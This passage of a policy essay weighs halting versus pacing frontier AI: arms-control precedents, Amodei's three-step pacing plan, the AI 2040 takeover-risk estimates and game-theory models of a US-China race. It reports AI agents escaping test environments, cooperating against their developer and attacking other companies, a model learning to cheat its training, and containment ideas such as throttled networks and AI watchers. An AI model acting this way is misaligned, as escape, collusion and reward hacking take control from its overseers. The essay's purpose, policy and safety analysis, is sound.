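Governments could instead agree to a fixed term, such as ten years, and set up an organisation to work out the conditions for ending the halt before the term was over. This would make it harder for one country to delay forever, but the race could resume when the term ended, with alignment still unsolved. The team thinks even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it wants to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments could end the pause early. A long halt also gives secret projects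 more time to succeed, and the team admits that leaders might eventually fear those projects enough to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### Missiles and germs

The best precedent for the rules on chips is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. The treaty allowed inspections for thirteen years. Inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh large departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. Soviet leaders had long objected to inspections on their territory, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty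 possible. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

Biological arms control went much worse. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the leak until 1992. The convention had no inspections, which might have exposed the programme earlier. Inspectors would still have had a hard job, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs and much of the same equipment is used to make vaccines.

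A halt to superintelligence would have to control both advanced chips and research into better training methods. Like missiles, the chips come from a few factories and inspectors can count them. The research is more like biology, because a small group can do it in private and much of it looks like legitimate work. If it continued in secret, it could make superintelligence possible on smaller computers, which inspectors could miss even if they accounted for every large cluster in the world.

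## Keeping a lead in order to slow down

The halt that MIRI drafted would end America's lead in AI. Some people who fear both a Chinese lead and a loss of control would instead keep America ahead of China but develop AI more slowly than American companies could. They would use the time to work on alignment and build the tools that an agreement would need. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies came out in favour of this.

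### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). An intelligence explosion would start with this kind of automation.

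The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about when that would be necessary could sign the same text. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names on the first day, including Amodei's. Willison (2026) also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

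The missing tools are partly technical and partly political. Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment set them out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Companies would first have to agree on what to limit, which might be their models' abilities, the compute they use, or the share of that compute used to build new systems. Somebody would then have to check that they complied, and the government would have to stop any company from defecting. Singer warns that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. The same tools would help verify a treaty with China, so people who want a full halt also have a reason to support this work.

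### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the July attack by OpenAI's agents, whose targets included the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

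His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
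2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, which Amodei models on the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The newspaper objects that those talks capped missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering everyday questions. Embedded evaluators could tell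 the difference, but China would have to admit them to its laboratories too.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align each model, not to stop training models altogether. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own. In his view, studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight.

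A pessimist could use the bacteria comparison against him. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the models of 2026, those of 2026 may be too weak for researchers to learn much about superintelligence. The extra time, like his six months of caution, helps only if the worst faults appear early. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that they do, because the agents cooperated against their developer's wishes, which is close to what people fear from stronger systems.

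### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*. Suppose America is six months ahead and drops to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after twelve months, during which America has made six months' worth of progress, so America has gained six months. If America drops to a quarter of its speed instead, China catches up after eight months, during which America has made two months' worth of progress, so the gain is still six months.

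ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts China about six or seven months behind. If that is right, America's present lead is too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. America would have to widen the lead, slow China down as well, or reach an agreement.

Amodei wants America to widen its lead by keeping its chip controls, tightening security at its laboratories and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The New Indian Express complains that he is asking America to slow down and to extend its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the restrictions slow China by more than caution slows America. But the restrictions make the third step harder, because Beijing has to negotiate about safety with a country that is trying to hold it back. Lorenzo Falcucci,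 a policy adviser, wrote in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei's case for export controls might be sound, but that China was unlikely to negotiate after he had called it a "grave danger".

China might also slow down without any new restrictions. Chinese laboratories save effort by distilling American models and copying methods that American companies have already proved, and they sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so China wouldn't keep going at full speed as it does in the example above. But even a lead of 13 or 14 months would only just reach the lower end of what Amodei wants.

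How much of its lead America loses also depends on how it slows down. ChinaTalk expects that limiting the compute or automated research companies may use would lose America a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If companies instead held back each new model for six months of extra testing, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might not shrink at all. The delay would give companies time to find faults that would harm customers, but it would do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside a company, because the companies would still be building more capable systems.

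Avi Parrack of Forethought is more optimistic about limiting compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't divide all their work into parallel experiments. On those figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a company that moved half of its research compute to safety would keep about 70% of its research speed. Parrack would cap spending on research but let companies run unlimited copies of their existing models, so that America kept its economic and military advantage. He also wants to use the slowdown to protect the laboratories from spies.

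All these calculations require a way to measure the lead. Bauschard points out that America might have the best model for mathematics while China used AI in more factories, and that the best model may change from one month to the next. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But if the size of the lead determines how cautious a country can be, a government that doesn't want to slow down can choose a measure that shows China close behind.

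### The reception in America

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal soon after Amodei published it, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Axios reported that he had already told a podcast in July that companies might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

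President Trump rejected the idea and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. The New Indian Express reports that he called the fear of AI a "hoax", and Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'* reports that he called the warnings about its safety a "sick conspiracy". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Beijing dismissed the calls as fearmongering.

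Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle to the second step. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. If even one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much of the risk would remain, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time to prevent that. The first step has fared better. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord had recommended similar measures to the whole industry. (The accord's title has "Super Intelligence" in it, in the government's broader sense.)

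### Whether companies use the time they have

The case for a lead assumes that whoever has one will give some of it up for safety. In 2026 two companies paused some of their training. OpenAI paused training after the July attack, and Axios reported in August that the company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after its agents escaped from another test environment, and then cancelled the release of a new model. Parrack estimates that the setbacks delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

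The companies gave something up by pausing, but the pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes a developer careful. OpenAI didn't have a comfortable lead over its closest rival. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game. OpenAI stopped because its agents had attacked other companies, which suggests that a frightening failure can make a developer stop even in a close race. That is encouraging for people who want to coordinate, and it casts some doubt on the claim that a developer must be far ahead to be careful. The pauses were also short and mostly spent repairing safeguards, and no developer has yet given up even six months to work on alignment.

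Parrack thinks a steadier pace might not slow America down if it prevented such accidents. This is plausible, although the evidence comes largely from one company's problems over one summer. A steadier pace would also be the easiest version of the policy to defend, because a company could adopt it out of self-interest.

Anthropic's own rules give a reason for doubt. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before developing more dangerous models, Anthropic used to pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under version 3.0 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

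This is consistent with Amodei's view that a developer needs a lead to be careful. But the competitor could be American, so even a large lead over China wouldn't oblige Anthropic to pause if OpenAI were a month behind. Only the second of Amodei's steps would solve that problem, and the US government has not permitted it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. He also reported that the companies were not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. If American companies won't show their secrets to evaluators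 they chose themselves, they will be much more reluctant to show them to inspectors sent by China.

### A paced race is still a race

Mowshowitz approves of most of what Amodei asks for, but he thinks Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. Anthropic tries to win customers and staff by being safer than its rivals, so that its rivals copy its precautions. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the precautions at the top are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify going faster.

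Amodei also avoids saying whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody, a question that divides the two sides and that Mowshowitz wants him to answer. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although a full pause had been the highest level of agreement in his September plan. One of his reasons is that authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, but that is an objection only to a pause without China. If he would support a pause that included everybody, keeping a lead is a way to survive until an agreement is possible. He is instead proposing a slower race if he opposes even that pause because he wants AI's benefits soon and believes that companies can build it safely.

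Hawks object to slowing down at all. Elliot Leavy, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), sided with Trump. Hawks can point out that America would certainly lose some time, while nobody knows how much safer a few extra months would make AI. The estimates from ChinaTalk and Parrack suggest that a moderate slowdown wouldn't give China the lead, but they depend on export controls still working and on China having less to copy. If either assumption turned out to be wrong, America might not find out until China had caught up.

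Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would be dangerous whether or not China could control its AI. He writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. But in the same essay he urges every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and admits that Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents. If American companies can't yet prevent these failures either, their lead protects much less against a loss of control than against China.

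Karpf distrusts the plan because of who wrote it. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should go, especially when it is about to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit could help Anthropic keep its lead. In November, Amodei responded by proposing legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing AI more generally. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Under such legislation, the government would enforce the pace on Anthropic too.

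No law of this kind would settle what America should do if it had used up its lead and alignment remained unsolved. Under Amodei's rule about China, American companies should then speed up again. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Mowshowitz doesn't see why Amodei expects to find that out in time.

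## Whether alignment can be solved within the time a lead buys

American companies could use up their lead over China without learning how to align a superintelligence. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six or seven months, and Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24. Nobody can measure how much time alignment needs, because nobody has aligned anything smarter than people. The available estimates of that time are judgements, largely from people who want AI to slow down.

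### What a delay might be worth

Some of the most detailed figures accompany *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit directed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's six authors, had already sorted the options in a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The post linked political will and months of delay to the chance that AI escapes human control and seizes power.

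*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the new estimates for a similar set of plans. The estimates assume that America starts attempting each plan in early 2029.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: America and China verify a joint slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: America sabotages China's projects and spends the wider lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
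| C+: American regulation slows the companies down | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The chances of avoiding a takeover are estimates by one author, Eli Lifland, who says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

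The table doesn't show how much safety each extra month adds. If the leading company gives up part of its lead, the dangerous period lasts only about a month longer than in a race, but Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 15 percentage points. A month can hardly account for all of that, and a company willing to pause is presumably also more careful in other ways. The joint slowdown lasts six times as long as the race, but Lifland expects it to include 5,000 times as much work by safety researchers (a million years instead of 200) and 200,000 times as much compute for safety.

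How much a lead helps depends on how much effort goes into safety during it. In the race in the table, as little as 1% of resources goes to safety. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that American rules might require companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety work that outsiders can inspect. A year under that rule would provide up to 25 times as much compute for safety as a year of racing. Companies' own promises are a poor substitute for such a rule. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the 20% of its compute that it had promised.

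The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), has two endings, depending on whether the leader gives up some of its lead. In the race ending, the companies keep going and people lose control. *AI 2040* directs readers to that ending if America races, and to the slowdown ending if the leading company pauses for a few months. But its authors don't consider such a pause safe. Hamamoto reports that, even with one, Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the chance of a takeover at about 70%, two others at about 50%, another at a third, and Greenblatt at 20%.

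Greenblatt and Larsen have also written advice for a company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months and whose leaders are willing to use it up. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports that even if the company follows the advice, a takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome".

The authors disagree much less about a long joint slowdown than about a race. In a race, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10% and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. With the slowdown, every author's estimate is between 70% and 81%. The slowdown therefore raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. The authors disagree mainly about how much alignment work people can do in a hurry.

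### Three months, a year and ten years

The value of a lead depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs two months of concentrated work if it is easy, nine months if it is moderately hard, and eight years if it is very hard. A lead that buys three months is then enough only if alignment is easy. Twelve months is enough if it is easy or moderately hard, and ten years is enough in all three cases.

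Since nobody knows which problem is the real one, imagine three people who assign different probabilities to each.

| | Easy / moderate / very hard | Success with 3 months | With 12 months | With 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% / 25% / 5% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Person in the middle | 30% / 40% / 30% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Pessimist | 5% / 15% / 80% | 5% | 20% | 100% |

Extending the lead from three months to twelve raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points for the person in the middle, 25 for the optimist and 15 for the pessimist. The optimist gains less because they already expect to succeed with three months, and the pessimist because they expect to fail even with twelve. The safety argument for a lead is therefore most persuasive to people who think alignment is moderately hard.

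Suppose America can either build a twelve-month lead or try to negotiate a ten-year halt, and that if the talks fail, its lead will be three months. On these numbers, the optimist should negotiate only if the talks have more than an 83% chance of success. The threshold is 57% for the person in the middle and 16% for the pessimist. Someone pessimistic about both alignment and diplomacy can therefore still prefer to negotiate.

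The example's assumptions favor both strategies. If the very hard problem needed thirty years, ten would not be enough, and only an open-ended halt would help. A leader also might not use the whole lead for alignment. Aschenbrenner's reasoning about war suggests that a president would keep some months in reserve. If the president reserved four months out of twelve, the remaining eight would be too few even for the moderate problem.

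### Whether alignment research needs the newest models

One objection to any slowdown is that it might also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons it might. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings about weak ones may not apply to strong ones. They may also need powerful systems to help with the research, as Aschenbrenner's plan assumes. Google DeepMind likewise hopes that future AI will improve human oversight or even replace it. If America halved the speed of AI development and alignment research slowed by half as well, researchers would gain very little from the extra years.

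They answer that faster development leaves less time with each generation of models. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the best model and use it in their research before a more dangerous one replaces it. They then reach every later generation knowing less than they would have at the slower pace. A company in a race also has a reason to assign its human and AI researchers to making models more capable.

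The two philosophers add that much safety research is useless unless a developer can stop making its AI more capable. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than its safety methods can handle. The developer can learn from tests that it is about to pass that point, but this knowledge is of little use if competition prevents it from stopping.

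This is a good answer to someone who wants to race, but it supports slow development better than a complete halt. During a halt, researchers could study today's models for as long as they liked but would never get better ones. *AI 2040* recommends a slowdown partly for this reason. According to Hamamoto, it is sympathetic to an indefinite halt and suggests that this might be the better plan. But it expects such a halt to collapse within a decade or so, and alignment research would have had less to work with in the meantime.

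In their scenario, companies therefore keep improving AI until it matches the best human experts in 2035, and then pause. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how people would use the pause. Billions of AI systems would work on alignment in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would first have to make the systems trustworthy enough not to fake their alignment work. Alexander thinks these precautions could contain AI as clever as the cleverest people, but not a superintelligence.

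A company with a short lead has a harder choice about when to pause. Each month of the pause achieves more if the company waits until its AI can do nearly all of the research. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends waiting until roughly that point, and accepts that the company might lose control of its AI before then. A company with a large lead could pause earlier as well.

The objection also depends on alignment coming from experiments on large models. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one commenter put more hope in theoretical work, such as MIRI's, and said compute was basically useless for it. If he is right, freezing the largest models would barely slow the useful kind of alignment research. But the timing of a theoretical breakthrough is even harder to predict, so a twelve-month lead would give little assurance of one.

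### A problem without a finish

In *Against the Manhattan Project Framing of AI Alignment* (2026), Dung and Simon Friederich deny that a crash programme can solve alignment the way the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, as the phrase "solving alignment in time" suggests. Séb Krier, a critic of *AI 2040*, recalls hearing in 2018, when he worked for the British government, that researchers needed to solve alignment and then simply hand the solution to the United Nations. He thought *AI 2040* was broadly similar, with more details. *AI 2040*'s reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, expects private companies to solve alignment bit by bit while regulators set minimum standards.

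Anthropic described something similar in 2025. Its researchers would audit a model several times during training, using different methods. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the likely cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again until the model seemed well aligned. If the model kept failing in the same way, they would change their plans or try to explain why alignment looked intractable.

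On this account, a lead gives time for more attempts. If each attempt took six weeks, three months would allow two and a year would allow eight. But the process ends when the model appears aligned "as best we can tell", and each attempt is another chance for a model that isn't aligned to pass the audit, so more attempts help only if the audits can distinguish aligned models from those that only appear aligned.

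Even an aligned model would not make the world safe by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other catastrophes that AI could cause. Katzke and Futerman also worry about two of them, misuse by whoever controls the AI and a preventive war. A third is that rapid changes could damage one part of society after another until all of it collapsed. The fourth is a gradual takeover by AI systems that do what they are told. For example, a company might let AI make its decisions because its competitors already did, and governments might follow, until people had little influence over either.

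Preventing these outcomes takes laws, negotiations and changes in institutions, which more capable AI can speed up only somewhat. A parliament may need years to pass a law even with brilliant advisers. A lead could therefore be long enough for the technical work but too short for the political work.

### What the evidence of 2026 can show

The escapes of OpenAI's agents in July and September 2026 show that a leading developer couldn't reliably control systems much weaker than a superintelligence. They are evidence against the view that alignment was nearly solved, but fixing alignment problems as they arise depends on failures like these, which appear while people can still stop training.

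Anthropic stopped the destructive behaviour that followed when Claude learned to cheat, which shows that researchers can find and correct some faults quickly. This doesn't show that the same methods would work on a system that understood its training better than its trainers did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that most current alignment methods will probably work only up to a certain level of ability. They think no evidence can be decisive until much more capable systems exist.

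How much people can learn from today's models also depends on how soon the intelligence explosion begins. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that there was about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. If it happens that soon, the systems that begin the explosion may resemble today's enough for experiments on current models to be a fair guide to them. But researchers would have only about two years left to run those experiments, and the systems the explosion produced might have very little in common with the ones that began it.

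### Which positions survive a change of mind

Suppose that everybody learned tomorrow how long alignment would take. Some positions would survive either answer, and others would not.

| Position | If alignment needed a few months | If it needed decades |
|---|---|---|
| Get a lead to make time for safety work | Works, if somebody spends the lead | Fails, because no lead is long enough |
| Get a lead to stop autocracies dominating | Keeps its force | Fails, because the winner can't control its AI |
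| Keep advanced chips from China | Keeps China behind | Slows one developer down |
| Halt until superintelligence is safe | Ends soon | Becomes much more important |
| Refuse to race for fear of war or a coup | Keeps its force | Keeps its force |

Chip controls have some use whether or not alignment can be solved within the time a lead buys, which helps explain why people with very different expectations of alignment support them. Kokotajlo thinks a race has only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a takeover, but his group's advice to policymakers includes enforcing the existing export controls. Mowshowitz, who thinks the present path will probably kill everyone, also wants to withhold chips from China. Both can support the controls without believing that America would use its lead well, because a developer with fewer chips builds dangerous AI more slowly.

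Greenblatt, by contrast, is the most hopeful of the five about a race, but he still co-wrote a plan to prevent one. His 55% chance of avoiding a takeover leaves a 45% chance of one, and almost anyone would give up a great deal to reduce that risk. Being more optimistic than other people who worry about AI is therefore not enough to justify racing. A person would have to think the risk was low, think a Chinese victory was nearly as bad as a takeover, or have no hope of an agreement.

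Beliefs about alignment matter more to the choice between slowing down and stopping. One commenter told the AI Futures Project that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. He wanted to use a long halt to make people more intelligent first, and guessed that he and Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought alignment was far harder than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo replied mostly that he didn't expect any halt to last long enough, because he thought raising the whole population's intelligence was very unlikely even within 60 years.

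People who don't know how hard alignment is could instead choose the plan that needs the fewest things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* applies this test to Barnett and Scher's comparison of strategies and concludes that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. This favours a halt only if those conditions are reasonably likely to be met. Even a plan with one condition can be the worst choice if it requires Washington and Beijing to agree to give up an extremely valuable technology.

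Any agreement would also depend on what the two governments believed about alignment after signing it. In *AI 2040*, America builds new data centres in Mongolia and China builds them in Canada, so that each country would lose much of its compute if the deal broke down. But Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the leading country could copy its models and methods to safety before anyone destroyed the chips, and might then end up ahead of its rival. In Forethought's view, the arrangement is stable only while both governments still believe that a fast intelligence explosion would carry an unacceptable risk of takeover, and a new president might not believe that.

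Progress in alignment research could weaken that conviction as easily as a change of president. A reviewer of the scenario, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, says that the speed of AI development should change as people learn how difficult alignment is. That is sensible, but the agreement could then come under the most strain when research is going well, because one government might decide before the other that it can race safely. The scenario would make nearly all AI research public, but the two governments could still interpret the same results differently, and the more optimistic one would have the stronger reason to leave the agreement.

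## What formal models say about racing and pausing

A government deciding whether to keep an agreement has to guess what the other government will do. Both sides of the dispute over China borrow from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices. Supporters of racing often say that America and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a pause can't last even if both would benefit from it. Opponents reply that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which a pause can last.

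### The prisoner's dilemma

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both are worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this game to represent the case for racing, which they oppose. Here is the game with America and China as the players. Higher numbers are better, and America's comes first.

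| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. America does better by racing in either case, and so does China. They therefore both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

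### The trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers are wrong. They lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophes it could cause, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers further.

| | China holds back | China races |
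|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

America now does better by holding back if it expects China to hold back, but still does better by racing if it expects China to race. A joint pause and a joint race are therefore both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. Katzke and Futerman rank the outcomes in the same order but score them 10, 2, 1 and 0, which puts a joint pause far ahead of the others.

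The game becomes a trust dilemma only when racing alone is worse than joint restraint. People sometimes attribute this change to how terrible a joint race would be, but that is only partly right. After the first of the three corrections, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that expects its rival to hold back can still get 4 by racing. Some dangers of a joint race also make racing alone worse. For example, a developer that skips precautions can lose control of its AI even if nobody is chasing it. But a danger that arises only when both countries race gives neither a reason to hold back when the other does.

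A joint race could also be so bad that a country would rather let its rival win. If each country still preferred racing alone to joint restraint, the two would be playing chicken, in which each wants to race only if the other does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave this out of their tables.

In a trust dilemma, each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that the more a country prefers a joint pause to a joint race, the less confidence it needs, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough. On their numbers, America should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that China will. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, the threshold is 33%.

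Neither figure is a measurement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order of their scores. The required confidence also depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman score this at 0, one point below a joint race, although they assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If the score were −20, America would need to be more than 72% confident, and inspections would have to be much better than their argument suggests. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom.

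### RAND's test for which game it is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, replace these scores with quantities that governments could debate. In their model, each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit A. The other receives B, which is smaller than A if being first is an advantage. Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

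A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 60. If one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 80%, which adds 0.3 × 80, or 24, to its expected payoff. If accelerating also subtracts 10 from its payoff, the country expects 74 from accelerating alone, so it will accelerate. If accelerating subtracts 40, it expects only 44, and joint restraint becomes stable.

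In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always accelerate too, even if c stands for human extinction. One country's acceleration already inflicts all of c on both, so the second adds no danger by accelerating. That assumption is questionable because two reckless projects are presumably more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues say that changing it would produce a different game. A careful country might also prevent the disaster by finishing first.

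Their second version has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, both countries earn something from the AI they already have. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these earnings matter more than the prize. In the example with a cost of 10, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable when it earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 14. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems distant.

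It isn't obvious that caution would benefit a country more than acceleration, although a reckless developer can lose time to accidents, as OpenAI did in 2026. Each country could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheated, but this threat works only if someone notices the cheating before it produces AGI. Once AGI exists, there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

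### How careful a leader can afford to be

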